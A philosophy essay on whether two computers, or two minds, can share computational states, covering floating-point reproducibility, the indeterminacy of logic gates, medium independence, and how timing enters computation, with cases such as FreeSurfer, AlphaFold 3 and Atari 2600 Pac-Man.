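Functionalists have good reasons to compare systems at the level of method. Comparing only inputs and outputs would make their view hard to distinguish from behaviourism. If they compared machine instructions instead, the PC and the Mac would be in different states, and a human and a creature with a very different nervous system could presumably never have the same kind of pain.

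But we can describe a method in more or less detail, as with abstract state machines. We have to decide which level of detail matters for minds, and a programming language doesn't determine the answer. A psychological theory is the natural basis for that decision. If the theory explains what people do by how much something hurts and what they believe about it, then two systems must agree on those variables at matching moments, and we can allow stuttering in between.

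Even if we have such a theory, and its variables are as easy to find in the two machines as i and total are in the simple version of the loop, those variables may still have different values in each machine.

### A sum that comes to 0 or 1

Suppose the list is now 10^16, 1 and −10^16, and total is a floating-point number, which a computer stores as a limited number of significant binary digits and a power of two. The usual 64-bit format has 53 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2^53, which is about 9 × 10^15, but only the even ones between 2^53 and 2^54. 10^16 + 1 lies in this range, halfway between 10^16 and 10^16 + 2. The standard rule breaks the tie by choosing the neighbour whose last significant binary digit is 0, which is 10^16 here. So total is still 10^16 after the second pass, and 0 after the third.

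Older PC processors kept floating-point numbers in 80-bit registers with 64 significant binary digits, enough to represent every whole number up to 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19. If total stays in one of these registers, it is 10^16 + 1 after the second pass and 1 after the third.

Both answers come from the same source code, and both machines add the same numbers in the same order. But the value of total differs between the machines from the second pass onwards, so no simulation relation that requires total to be equal can pair their states. This time the program's own variables fail to match, even though the compiler has kept them.

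Monniaux shows how easily such differences arise. On the older processors, a value lost its extra digits whenever the compiler moved it from a register to memory, and whether the compiler did so depended on the optimisation settings and the surrounding code. One of his programs squares 10^308 and divides the result by 10^308. It printed 10^308 if the square stayed in a register, and infinity if the square went through memory, where it was too big for the 64-bit format. Adding a line to print the square changed the answer. He also describes a user of the language OCaml on an Intel Mac who reported a bug because two ways of running the same program gave slightly different results. One used the 80-bit registers and the other used a newer part of the same processor.

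Compilers for 64-bit PCs now normally use the newer part, which rounds to the 64-bit format at every step, so the ordinary version of our sum gives 0 on both machines. But according to *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021), all x86-64 processors still support the 80-bit format, and gcc uses it for C's "long double" number type. On current Macs, a long double uses the 64-bit format. A programmer who declares total as a long double can therefore still get 1 on a PC and 0 on a Mac.

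Rounding also makes the order of the additions matter. If a machine keeps two subtotals, 10^16 and −10^16 cancel in one while the 1 stays in the other, so even the 64-bit format gives 1. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) explains that in neural networks the order depends on the hardware and on which routine the software selects for it, and that the model's author doesn't choose it. C compilers can also combine a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice, which Monniaux and Boulmé note may change the result slightly.

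### Brain scans and proteins

Gronenschild, Habets and colleagues (2012), in *The Effects of FreeSurfer Version, Workstation Type, and Macintosh Operating System Version*, tested whether such tiny differences stay tiny in FreeSurfer, a package that measures the volumes of brain structures and the thickness of the cortex from MRI scans. They processed scans of 30 people (ten patients with a psychotic disorder, ten siblings of patients and ten controls) with three versions of FreeSurfer, on several Macs and a Hewlett-Packard workstation.

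Runs gave identical results when repeated on the same machine or on another Mac with the same version of the operating system, but results differed between a Mac and the HP. Depending on the version of FreeSurfer, volumes differed by an average of 3.4 to 4.3 per cent and thicknesses by 1.5 to 1.6 per cent. The difference in volume for individual structures ranged from almost nothing to 55 per cent. The volume differences went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, and none was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Three or four of the 68 thickness measurements did differ significantly in the two older versions of FreeSurfer.

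However, this comparison didn't isolate the effect of hardware. All the machines had Intel processors, but the Macs used a 32-bit build of FreeSurfer, while the HP ran Linux and used a 64-bit build. Changing only the version of the Macs' operating system altered the results almost as much as switching to the HP did.

Glatard, Lewis and colleagues (2015), in *Reproducibility of neuroimaging analyses across operating systems*, traced some differences of this kind to their source. They ran the same compiled programs on two groups of Intel machines with different versions of Linux, and recorded the programs' calls to the system's math library. In the run they examined of one program, which outlines structures deep in the brain, the first 43 million calls matched. Then the two versions of the library's cosine function returned values that differed by a single bit. Within another million calls,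 the two runs were calling different functions, probably because the program uses rounded values to decide how many times to repeat certain loops.

From that point the machines took different steps as well as holding different numbers, so even a relation that compared only the steps would have failed. Across 150 people and 15 structures, only 12.7 per cent of the outlines were identical. A simpler program in the same package, which separates the brain from the rest of the head, gave identical results for all 150 people.

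Pazienza (2026), in *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction*, comes closer to changing only the chip. The experiment used AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the structure of proteins and of the molecules that bind to them. The program generates five candidate structures for each random seed, a number that fixes its random choices, and ranks them by a confidence score. Pazienza ran it on 60 combinations of a protein and a small molecule, with five seeds for each, on two generations of TPU, Google's own chip for machine learning. The inputs, seeds, model weights, compiler version and numerical precision settings were identical, but the compiler generated different code for each chip.

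The top-ranked candidate changed in 18.0 per cent of the 300 predictions. Recompiling the program on the same TPU never changed it. The predicted structures barely changed, and an exploratory analysis suggests that the top-ranked candidate mostly changed when the top two had almost equal scores. Changing the platform turned a correct top prediction into an incorrect one, or the reverse, in 3.3 to 3.7 per cent of cases, while using a new seed did so in about 10 per cent.

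There is less evidence about x86-64 and Apple's chips in particular, but *Make the most of what you have* (2025), a thesis on matrix algorithms, reports an experiment run on both an Intel Mac and a newer Mac with an Apple chip. The numerical error levelled off about a thousand times higher on the Apple chip, and the author couldn't find out why. *Valori* (2025) reports a milder case, in which an x86 and an Arm machine each computed a list of numbers to represent the same piece of data. The five entries that the paper compares all differed in their last bits, though the two lists as a whole were almost identical.

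We shouldn't think of these differences as random noise. *OPEN-1B* (2026) distinguishes determinism, where one machine gives the same result every time, from reproducibility, where different machines agree. The FreeSurfer workstations were deterministic and still disagreed with one another. (Programs that read the clock or run several threads at once can also diverge, for reasons to do with timing.)

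Some floating-point programs do match exactly across processors. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026) reports that Pulse, a simulator of human physiology, gave bit-identical results on Intel and AMD processors, which share the x86-64 instruction set. Its results on an Apple laptop did not match completely, but the laptop was emulating an x86-64 processor, and the paper attributes the mismatch to the emulator. It is therefore unclear whether a version compiled for Arm would match.

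### Completing the program

A functionalist can reply that these machines weren't running the same program. C doesn't fully determine how precisely a computer keeps intermediate results, so the text of the adding program is an incomplete description of a computation. If we complete it by specifying the precision, the rounding and the order of every operation, the machine that gives 0 and the machine that gives 1 are performing different computations, and we have no reason to expect them to share all their states.

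I think the reply is right about the arithmetic.

Engineers can also design programs to give identical output on different processors. Karim (2026), in *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic*, converted language models to whole-number arithmetic and fixed the size of every number, the rounding rule and the order of operations. An Apple M3 Max and an AMD server processor then gave bit-identical output from a model with about half a billion parameters. Karim stresses that this requires a specification that leaves nothing open, and that avoiding floating-point numbers is neither necessary nor sufficient. The preprint comes from the company behind the software, so the result needs independent confirmation.

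The practical drawback is that the machines no longer run quite the original program, and Karim claims no gain in speed over ordinary floating-point software. In a test, the converted model and the floating-point version ranked the same next word or word fragment first at 509 of 512 positions in a text. The other three were near-ties. When a model is generating text, one such difference can change everything after it. Pazienza tried a less drastic remedy, raising the precision of AlphaFold 3's main network and its matrix calculations. Five kinds of chip then agreed on nearly every prediction.

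The consequences for philosophy are more serious. Under the completed description, we have to check the compilers, mathematical libraries and processors before claiming that the PC and the Mac are ever in the same state. The example was attractive because the shared program seemed to guarantee that they would be. If the description specifies every bit, two machines that differ only in the last binary digit of a number are in different computational states. If mental states were divided this finely, two people could hardly ever share one, and a human and an octopus would be even less likely to.

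If we instead count two values as the same when they are close enough, we still can't sort states into kinds. With a tolerance of 1, a total of 0 matches a total of 1, and 1 matches 2, but 0 doesn't match 2. Dividing the values into fixed bands avoids this, but two almost equal values may then fall on opposite sides of a boundary. Close states also don't always lead to close states, as the loops in the brain-imaging program and the near-ties in AlphaFold 3 show.

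Digital circuits avoid the problem by leaving a gap between the low and high voltage ranges. While the odd-even circuit works properly, its stored voltage is never in that gap when the clock ticks, so small physical differences don't change its computational state. A functionalist who wants mental states to stay the same despite differences in rounding needs either similar gaps between those states or some other reason why small differences rarely change which state a system is in. Whether pains and beliefs meet either condition is a question for psychology.

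## Is a computational state fixed by the mechanism alone, or also by its meaning and use?

With the PC and the Mac, the problem was to find one computation in two different physical processes. The reverse problem is that one physical process might count as several computations. For example, an electronic gate with two input wires and one output wire might give 5 volts if both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. To describe this as a computation on binary digits, we have to decide which voltage represents 1.

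| Inputs | Output | If 5 V is 1 and 0 V is 0 | If 5 V is 0 and 0 V is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 V, 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| 5 V, 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 0 V, 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 0 V, 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

If 1 means "true" and 0 means "false", the third column is the logical operation AND, which gives true only if both inputs are true. The last column is OR, which gives false only if both inputs are false. Engineers usually let the higher voltage stand for 1, but *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet* (2019) points out that an ordinary AND gate can also compute OR, if the lower voltage stands for 1 instead. Philosophers call this the indeterminacy of computation.

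The ambiguity affects arithmetic too. Suppose we also connect the same two inputs to an exclusive-or gate (high output if exactly one input is high), as in the odd-even circuit. If 5 volts stands for 1, the pair of gates adds two binary digits. The original gate gives the carry and the new one gives the units, so 1 and 1 produce 10, which is binary for 2. If 5 volts stands for 0, the pair gives the sum plus one: 0 and 0 produce 01, 0 and 1 produce 10, and 1 and 1 produce 11.

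### A gate with three voltages

Always calling the higher voltage 1 doesn't avoid the problem for every gate. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, describes a gate that responds differently to low (0–3 volts), medium (4–6 volts) and high (7–10 volts) voltages. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise.

To describe this gate in binary terms, we have to group the medium voltages with either the low or the high ones. Either way, the higher group is 1. If we group them with the low ones, the gate computes AND, because the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If we group them with the high ones, it computes OR, because the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0.

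This result is much more modest than Putnam's argument about the rock. The gate meets Chalmers's conditions for implementing both descriptions, because each groups neighbouring voltages in a natural way and holds for every combination of inputs. Shagrir claims only that an engineer could build devices of any size that implement two equally complex automata at once. For example, he combines this gate with another, whose output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. The pair adds binary digits under one grouping and acts as two OR gates under the other.

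A third device of Shagrir's outputs high if both inputs are high, low if either is low, and medium otherwise. It computes AND on both groupings. But if both inputs are medium, it takes 0 and 0 to 0 on one grouping and 1 and 1 to 1 on the other. So, as with the relabelled odd-even circuit, we can know which automaton the device implements without knowing which of the automaton's states it is in.

### Apples and oranges

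On the semantic view, the content of a system's states (what they represent) helps determine which computation it performs. Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation Without Representation*, sets out Sprevak's simple 2010 argument for this view. We can't say whether the two-voltage gate is an AND gate or an OR gate without knowing whether 5 volts represents 1 or 0, so we need at least that much content to individuate computations.

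Shagrir's argument has four steps:

1. A physical system can implement several automata at the same time.
2. When we classify the system by its computation, we may count one of these automata in one context and a different one in another.
3. So something must determine which automaton counts in a given context.
4. What determines this is, at least in part, the content of the system's states.

If so, classifying systems by their computations involves taking their content into account.

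The three-voltage gates establish step 1. For step 2, Shagrir compares the three-voltage adder with an ordinary one. If people use both devices for addition, we would say that the devices perform the same computation, even though only the three-voltage one also implements a pair of OR gates. If someone then used the three-voltage device for a different task that relies on the OR gates, the two devices would no longer be performing the same computation in their current tasks. The voltages can't explain this change, because the device works exactly as before.

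Shagrir supports step 4 with a sensor whose low and medium outputs mean apples and whose high output means oranges. The relevant grouping puts low and medium together, so the sensor computes AND. If we move the sensor to an environment where its medium output means oranges, the relevant grouping gives OR. The grouping depends on which voltages have the same content, so the sensor would still compute AND if low and medium meant green and high meant red.

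However, this criterion doesn't settle whether the two-voltage gate is an AND gate or an OR gate, because its two voltages differ in content either way. To decide, we need to know what each voltage represents, as Sprevak's argument requires.

On the semantic view, computational states depend partly on meaning, so two physically identical sensors can be in different computational states if their states mean different things. The view still doesn't tie computational states to any particular material. Shagrir accepts that the contents of a laptop's states may come from its designers and users, although he thinks there is an entirely objective fact about which automata the laptop implements.

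This creates a problem for anyone who hopes to explain meaning by computation. Piccinini objects that if a thought has its content because of the computations in the brain, and those computations are what they are because of their content, then the explanation is circular. Shagrir replies that a computational theory of the mind can still avoid mental terms if it also explains the content of computational states without them. This removes the circle, but the theory then needs a separate account of content, and philosophers have yet to agree on one.

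### Leaving meaning out

Chalmers deliberately left content out of his account of implementation. He argued that computations are specified syntactically, by the form of symbols and the rules for changing them. Turing defined his machines this way. A Turing machine with randomly chosen rules may have no sensible interpretation, but something could still implement it. Engineers who want a computer to run a program check that its parts have the right causal organisation, and don't need to know what its states mean. Chalmers also thought content was so poorly understood that it needed a foundation itself. If every implementation of some computation does share a content, he wanted that to follow from the theory, not to be part of the definition.

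On this syntactic view, the two-voltage gate implements both AND and OR, and there is no further fact about which one it "really" computes. Shagrir accepts this as an account of implementation, but disagrees with Chalmers because he thinks computing involves more than implementing an automaton. The dispute is partly about what to call a computation, and Chalmers favours allowing several notions.

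On the syntactic view, computational states don't depend on the hardware's material, or on anything outside the system except where we count outside events as inputs and outputs. But a state is always relative to an automaton and a mapping. This is harmless for a PC, since we can just say which mapping we mean. It is more awkward for a functionalist, because whether someone is in pain doesn't seem to be relative to how anyone groups the states of their brain. Shagrir suggests that Chalmers's supporters could say that implementing the right automaton is enough for a mind, whatever else the system implements. That explains having a mind, but implementing the right automaton doesn't fix which of its states the system is in, as with the gate that computes AND in two ways. Chalmers's supporters would therefore need another reason to say that a person is in pain at one moment and not at another.

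### What the mechanism does

According to the mechanistic view, we can individuate computations by describing a mechanism's parts and what they do, without mentioning content. Its defenders disagree about how much of the world this description has to include.

Dewhurst thinks that a table of voltages is enough to identify a computation. The mirror image of our two-voltage gate gives 0 volts only if both inputs are at 0 volts. If we put the two gates in one circuit, we can tell them apart without deciding which voltage stands for 1. Dewhurst accepts that it is indeterminate which gate computes AND, but says this is a question about logic, which arises only after we have identified the computation.

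But a table of voltages describes the hardware, so by this standard a two-voltage adder and a three-voltage adder perform different computations even when they follow the same algorithm. Dewhurst accepts this result but admits that his argument, taken to its extreme, might imply that no two systems are computationally equivalent. He suggests that experts could decide which physical differences matter, as they do when they compare cardiovascular systems. Without such a distinction, he would have to accept the extreme conclusion, and the PC and the Mac could never be in the same computational state.

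The philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo tries to avoid this by describing voltages only by how the device treats them. In his example, one device treats all voltages from 0 to 4 volts alike and all those from 5 to 10 alike, while another has the ranges 0 to 5 and 6 to 10. If we give both lower ranges one name and both upper ranges another, the devices have the same input-output table, so they are computationally equivalent. Their computational states are again independent of the material, and depend instead on which differences affect the operation of a device whose function is to compute.

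Coelho Mollo still holds that a three-voltage gate is never equivalent to a two-voltage one, because the three-voltage gate can do more. Shagrir finds this implausible. A factory might make sensors that all detect something by computing AND. If someone discovered that a few of them also distinguish a third voltage, which makes no difference to the detecting, we would not conclude that those few had been performing a different computation. A similar problem arises for whole processors. If unused abilities count, a PC with 80-bit registers is presumably in different computational states from one without them, even while running a program that never uses those registers.

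Piccinini agrees with Shagrir that something outside the device may determine which automaton counts, but denies that it has to be content. He appeals instead to wide functions, which a system has partly because of how it interacts with its surroundings. It may be enough to consider how a computer interacts with its keyboard and display, or how an animal's nervous system interacts with its sense receptors and muscle fibres.

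Suppose our three-voltage gate controls an arm, which moves when the output is high and stays still when it is low or medium. This seems to settle that the gate computes AND. Shagrir replies with a slightly different case, in which a medium output moves the arm a little. We then have to decide whether a small movement counts as moving or as staying still before we can use the movements to group the voltages. Appealing to the arm's effects on other things may only repeat the problem. If a large movement reaches the apples on a tree, a small one might reach just the small apples.

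In *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, Fresco, Artiga and Wolf respond by appealing, where necessary, to functions that are distal as well as wide. Distal functions lie further along the chain of effects. For example, a heart contracts, which pumps blood, which supplies the body with oxygen. If the function of an animal's leg movements is to escape from predators, then a movement too small to help it escape can count as no movement. The movements can therefore be grouped by their function, without anyone having to say what any voltage represents.

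Shagrir gives another case, where content and function conflict. The gate's low output means apples and its medium and high outputs mean oranges, but the arm moves only when the output is high. We have to treat the gate as computing OR to explain how the system sorts fruit, but as computing AND to explain how it moves the arm. Since scientists do give computational explanations of tasks like sorting and recognising, he concludes that content sometimes determines which computation counts. If function and content never conflict, he says, then function merely specifies what content consists in, which the semantic view allows.

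If we accept that last reply, it is hard to see what could refute the semantic view, because any function wide enough to select the right automaton could count as content. We could also conclude from the fruit example that the device performs both computations and that each explains something different. But whether the sensor represents oranges or has the function of responding to them, its computational state depends on something beyond its own circuits. On both Piccinini's and Shagrir's views, two identical gates can perform different computations if they have different jobs.

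The surroundings of the PC and the Mac are easy to describe, because their manufacturers specify which voltages count as which bits and both screens show 20 at the end of the adding program. Nobody specified this for brains, so a functionalist who accepts either view needs a theory of natural functions or of natural content.

### Is there only one binary digit?

Structuralists about computation hold that a system's causal structure alone determines what it computes. Chalmers is usually counted among them. Doherty argues in an unpublished draft, *Computational Individuation*, that this view leads to the absurd conclusion that there is only one binary digit.

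The proof starts with a system that contains gates for NOT, AND and OR, and a function f that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. If we apply f everywhere, the table for NOT stays the same, and the tables for AND and OR swap, because "not (x and y)" is equivalent to "(not x) or (not y)". The overall pattern is therefore unchanged, and mathematicians call a rearrangement that preserves a structure an automorphism. If 0 and 1 occupy the same position in the structure, and there is nothing to them but their position, then they are the same digit. Philosophers of mathematics have a similar puzzle about i and −i, which can be swapped without affecting the structure of the complex numbers.

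The proof's weak point is that it exchanges AND and OR. An automorphism must normally preserve each operation separately, and the draft grants that f does not preserve AND. Our two-voltage gate shows why. It always gives 0 volts when its inputs differ, so the two voltages play different roles in it, and we can say so without labelling either. The proof works only if structuralists must also treat the two kinds of gate as interchangeable. They accept that we can read any gate as AND or as OR, but that doesn't commit them to saying that a gate and its mirror image, side by side in one circuit, are the same.

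Even a perfect symmetry wouldn't show that there was only one digit, because the two middle rows of the gate's table need inputs that differ. With a single digit, the table would have only one row. *Computational Individuation* extends the objection to Coelho Mollo's classes of voltages, but with the same gap. In Coelho Mollo's first device, the output always falls in the same class when the inputs differ, so exchanging the classes produces the mirror-image device.

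Doherty later helped to answer this objection in *Structuralism, indiscernibility, and physical computation* (Doherty and Dewhurst, 2022). Doherty and Dewhurst adapt a solution to the mathematical puzzle, based on David Hilbert's work, and argue that it rescues structuralism from both the one-digit conclusion and the original indeterminacy. They acknowledge that the resulting view might still imply that everything computes in some sense.

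### Locks, sprinklers and neurons

Defenders of the mechanistic view also have to explain which mechanisms compute. Piccinini's answer relies on medium independence. In his account, a mechanism computes if its function is to process physical states by a rule that is sensitive only to certain differences between them. The circuits of a calculator, for example, respond to differences in voltage but not to colour or weight. Maley argues that this account faces a dilemma about how we find out that a rule is medium independent.

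If we identify computational states by observing what a system responds to, then an ordinary cylinder lock computes. Its input is the pattern of heights along the key, its internal state is the setting of its pins, and its output is to lock or unlock. The key can be brass or steel, hot or cold, since only the heights matter. Maley says the same of rotating lawn sprinklers, bicycle gears, torque wrenches and pistons. Piccinini can't exclude them by saying that their function isn't to compute, because he is trying to define computing. He can't require the inputs to be digital either, because he wants his account to cover analog computers, which work with continuously varying quantities. And if he required a computer to contain an explicit list of its rules, he would exclude many hard-wired computers.

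The alternative is to start with a rule whose definition mentions no medium. This works well for the PC and the Mac, since people designed them to carry out such rules. Brains weren't designed this way, so neuroscientists have to discover how neurons behave and write equations for it. Their findings don't show that the rule those equations describe is independent of voltages in nerve cells. We could stipulate that it is independent, but then the account would no longer help us find out whether the brain computes.

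Piccinini and the neuroscientist Sonya Bahar offered two reasons to think that trains of neural spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send, are medium independent. Spikes are similar whether they come from sight, hearing or touch, and a silicon circuit could produce them too. Maley replies that the similarity concerns only what causes the spikes, and that the point about silicon shows only that spikes are multiply realizable, as corkscrews are.

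Piccinini could respond that a lock's job, like a corkscrew's, is medium dependent, because any description of it has to mention a key and a door. But similar reasoning seems to make a neuron's job medium dependent too, because neurons have to respond to neurotransmitters and release them. If we may ignore the chemicals and describe only the pattern of spikes, we may also ignore the lock's metal and describe only the pattern of heights. Piccinini therefore needs a reason to treat locks and neurons differently.

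He could also accept that locks compute, in a very simple way. Shagrir thinks we can tolerate modest forms of the view that computation is everywhere. But Piccinini wants to exclude such cases, and the claim that the brain computes would be less informative if a padlock did too. Maley prefers to reintroduce representation, which would exclude locks and sprinklers if their states represent nothing.

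Maley's objection is less damaging to computers than to brains, and Williams's *Two senses of medium independence* helps explain why. A formal description can be independent of any medium in the way that the rules of chess are. The philosopher John Haugeland points out that people could play chess with radio-controlled helicopters on rooftops, whereas football depends on the size of the field. Piccinini uses the term differently, starting with a mechanism and leaving physical details out of its description. Williams argues that we can reject the claim that all computation is medium independent in Piccinini's sense and still hold that digital computers implement formal descriptions.

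So the PC and the Mac may share states because both implement the same formal description, whether or not Piccinini's account covers every kind of computation. But Maley thinks the brain is more likely to be an analog computer. His model for this is the differential analyser, a machine that solves equations with moving parts. The parts' rotations and displacements represent quantities, so an account of how the machine computes has to include them. If neural computation works in a similar way, two machines running the same program are a poor guide to what two brains would need to have in common.

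## What does setting timing aside leave out, and when is timing part of the computation?

We can write a run of a program as a list of pairs, each giving a state and the time at which the machine enters it. If we take the states of the adding program to be the values of total, and measure time in nanoseconds, a run on each machine might look like this:

- PC: (0, 0), (5, 10), (9, 20), (12, 30), (20, 40)
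- Mac: (0, 0), (5, 8), (9, 16), (12, 60), (20, 68)

The Mac is quicker on most passes but loses time on the third, perhaps because the next number was slow to arrive from memory. Without the times, the two lists are identical.

The times in a run contain several kinds of information, and "modulo timing" doesn't specify how much of it to discard. We could keep the order of states within each part of the machine, the relative order of events in parts that run at the same time, the ratios between durations, or the durations as measured by an outside clock. Each includes the ones before it. We can separate them exactly by asking how far we can alter the times without changing what we want to keep.

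| What we keep | How we may alter the times | A difference we then ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Order within each part | Any way that keeps each part's own times increasing, even if we treat each part differently | One processor stalls while another runs on |
| Relative order across parts | Any way that keeps earlier times earlier, if we treat all parts alike | The whole machine runs in fits and starts |
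| Ratios of durations | Multiply all times by one positive number, or shift them all equally | The whole machine runs at a thousandth of the speed |
| Durations in outside time | Shift them all equally | The run starts tomorrow instead of today |

For a vending machine with a single state at a time, the first two rows come to the same thing, so Putnam's machine tables keep order and nothing else. Chalmers's combinatorial-state automata also keep the relative order of changes in different parts, because all their components change together at each step. Neither keeps ratios. The PC and the Mac don't match in their ratios either, since the third pass takes as long as the second on the PC and 5.5 times as long on the Mac. (A simulation relation already allows for this, through stuttering.)

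People who imagine a mind running a thousand times slower usually imagine every part slowing equally. This sets aside only how long each process takes in outside time and keeps the ratios between those durations. Even if a pain could survive a uniform slowdown, it might not survive if half of the brain ran a thousand times slower than the other half.

*A Semantic Model for Interacting Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) formalizes the idea of keeping only the order of steps. It represents behaviour as a stream of time-stamped observations, and describes one component as "oblivious to time" because its time stamps can be any increasing sequence, with one restriction. The sequence can't fit infinitely many steps into a finite time, as 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on would.

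Relative order is sometimes less definite than the table suggests. In a synchronous circuit, one clock controls when every part changes, so any two events are either simultaneous or in a definite order. An asynchronous circuit has no common clock, and its design fixes the order of two events only if signals connect them. Matherat and Jaekel, in *Concurrent computing machines and physical space-time*, compare this contrast to the one between Newtonian physics, where all events share a single timeline, and relativity, where some pairs of events have no fixed order. So when we set timing aside for an asynchronous machine, we can only be expected to keep the order of events that could affect one another.

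### Races and clocks

Setting timing aside is safe if timing never affects which states a machine goes through. In many programs it does.

Suppose we split the adding program so that one process adds 5 to total while another adds 4. Each process copies total into a register, adds its number there, and copies the result back. If the first process finishes before the second starts, total goes from 0 to 5 to 9. If both copy total while it is still 0, one writes back 5 and the other writes back 4, so total ends up as whichever was written last. Programmers call this dependence on timing a race condition.

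The six steps can occur in 20 different orders that keep each process's own steps in sequence. Two of these orders give 9, nine give 5 and nine give 4. Each process executes the same instructions in the same sequence in every case, so we need to know the relative order of the two processes' steps to tell what the states will be. Slowing both processes equally would preserve that order. But the difference in speed between a PC and a Mac isn't uniform, and even on one machine a background task may delay one process and not the other.

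The usual remedy is a lock, which prevents one process from accessing total while the other is using it. The final answer is then always 9, although total may be 4 or 5 along the way. *High-Performance Deterministic Concurrency using Lingua Franca* (2023) describes a language with a stricter remedy. Every event in a Lingua Franca program has a tag that orders it on a logical timeline, so the outcome doesn't depend on which process is faster. By default, the system also waits to handle an event until physical time has passed the time in its tag, which keeps events from happening too early. Programmers can add deadlines to detect events that happen too late. If they don't need physical time, they can switch off the connection to it and keep only the order.

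A program can also depend on timing without containing a race. Suppose now() gives the time in microseconds:

```
start = now();
while (now() - start < 1000)
    total = total + 1;
```

If total starts at 0 and each pass takes one microsecond, the program stops when total is about 1,000. On a machine that takes two microseconds per pass, it stops at about 500. Both machines follow the program correctly.

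One answer is to treat the clock readings as inputs. Two machines that received the same readings in the same order would go through the same values of total, just as two machines given the same list do. This is a reasonable way to save the claim about the PC and the Mac, but it makes the claim less useful because timing still affects the states through the inputs. When both machines read an accurate clock, the slower one gets different readings. The readings would match if each machine's clock slowed down along with its processor, and the program couldn't detect the change because the ratios would stay the same.

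### Deadlines

In real-time computing, an output is correct only if it comes at the right physical time. *Real-Time Computing*, a 1994 survey by Shin and Ramanathan, gives the example of antilock brakes. At regular intervals, a task reads the pressure on the brake pedal and the speed of each wheel, works out whether a wheel has locked, and adjusts the valves if it has. If the adjustment comes too late, the car may already be spinning.

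Shin and Ramanathan call a deadline like this hard, because missing it can be catastrophic. With a firm deadline, a late result is useless but missing the deadline does no great harm, as they say is the case for many database transactions. With a soft deadline, a late result still has some value, which falls as time passes.

The deadlines come from the application. In their example, an air-defence system must destroy a missile within 15 seconds of detecting it. To do so, it has to identify the missile within 0.2 seconds, engage an interceptor within 5 seconds of detection, and launch the interceptor within half a second after that. Each of these deadlines imposes further ones on smaller tasks. A programmer who had the code but knew nothing about missiles couldn't work out any of these figures.

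Real-time computing requires meeting deadlines, and the schedule that finishes all the work soonest may not meet them. Shin and Ramanathan give an example in which two processors share six tasks. One schedule finishes all six by time 26, and another takes until time 31. But one task has a deadline of 16, and only the slower schedule meets it, so a real-time engineer would have to reject the faster one.

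These engineers have to show in advance that the system will meet its deadlines. Shin and Ramanathan report that designers of real-time systems therefore seldom use virtual memory and try to avoid caches, the small, fast memories that hold copies of recently used data. A cache makes a processor faster on average, but it is hard to predict whether it will hold the next number the program needs. A cache would affect how long our adding program takes, but not its result of 20.

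### The rectangular dots of Pac-Man

Pac-Man eats round dots in the arcade game but rectangles in the version Atari sold for its 2600 home console. In *Computing in the nick of time*, Ritchie and Klein argue that we can't explain this difference without considering both the program's operations and how long they take.

Under the American standard, the electron beam in a cathode-ray television draws one line every 63.6 microseconds. The Atari 2600 has no video memory where a program could prepare a whole picture, and its processor runs at 1.19 million cycles a second, according to *Atari 2600 Specifications*. The program therefore has to supply the picture line by line, as the beam moves, to a chip called the Television Interface Adaptor (TIA). According to a programmer's guide on AtariAge, the console's oscillator ticks 228 times during a line and the processor completes one cycle every three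 ticks, so the program has 76 cycles per line.

That is very little, because copying a value from memory to the TIA takes at least six cycles. 8bitworkshop's *The Versatile Playfield Kernel*, a tutorial for programmers, counts nine values to update if two moving figures and the background all change on every line. Copying those nine values would take at least 54 cycles, not counting any calculation. A new frame begins every sixtieth of a second, and most of the game's logic has to run during the 70 lines of each frame that don't show on the screen. Those lines give the program 5,320 cycles to move the characters and keep the score.

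The TIA can draw only five movable objects, far fewer than the number of wafers, so the game draws the wafers as part of the background, like the walls. The chip stores the background for one line as 20 bits, which cover the left half of the screen, and fills the right half with a copy or a mirror image. This works until Pac-Man eats a wafer on one side of the maze and leaves its counterpart on the other. From then on, the program has to give the chip one set of bits for the left half of the line and another for the right half, while the beam is crossing the screen.

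According to the guide's figures, the beam is off for the first 68 ticks of each line and spends the next 160 crossing the screen, at four ticks per background bit. If the chip is making a copy, it draws the first four bits on the left between ticks 68 and 84, and starts to draw them again on the right at tick 148. New values for those bits must therefore arrive between ticks 84 and 148, a window of about 18 microseconds. Early values spoil the left half of the picture, and if the new values are late, the old ones appear again on the right.

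The program also has to work out what the new values are. Ritchie and Klein quote Nick Montfort and Ian Bogost's history of the console, which explains that the program kept its record of which wafers remained separate from their positions on the screen. It then needed a series of slow bit operations to put this information into the peculiar order the TIA requires. The processor couldn't do all this quickly enough to draw round dots, so, in Ritchie and Klein's words, "the best programmers could only make elongated lozenges".

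The rules of Pac-Man can't explain the rectangles, because the arcade machine follows much the same rules. Describing a procedure that computes the right background bits from the state of the game isn't enough either, because other programs for the same processor could produce those bits too late for the beam.

I think timing explains the program better than it explains the shape of the wafers. That shape is partly due to the chip's design, since a background bit on the 2600 is four pixels wide however fast the program runs, and no wafer could be narrower than that. It is also partly due to speed, since a far faster processor could in principle have drawn round dots by changing the background's colour from one pixel to the next.

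Ritchie and Klein also call the console's deadlines hard, because regularly missing them would ruin the game. By Shin and Ramanathan's definitions, the deadlines seem closer to firm, since late bits are useless but a single bad line isn't catastrophic. This doesn't affect the argument, because a late result is wrong under either kind of deadline.

The 2600 has an even clearer case of timing as part of an output. To set the horizontal position of a movable figure, a program writes to a special register. The TIA ignores the value and uses only the time of the write. If the beam is 60 ticks into the visible part of a line, the figure will appear 60 ticks in. Two runs could therefore execute the same instructions on the same data and put the figure in different places, because one of them paused for a few microseconds before the write.

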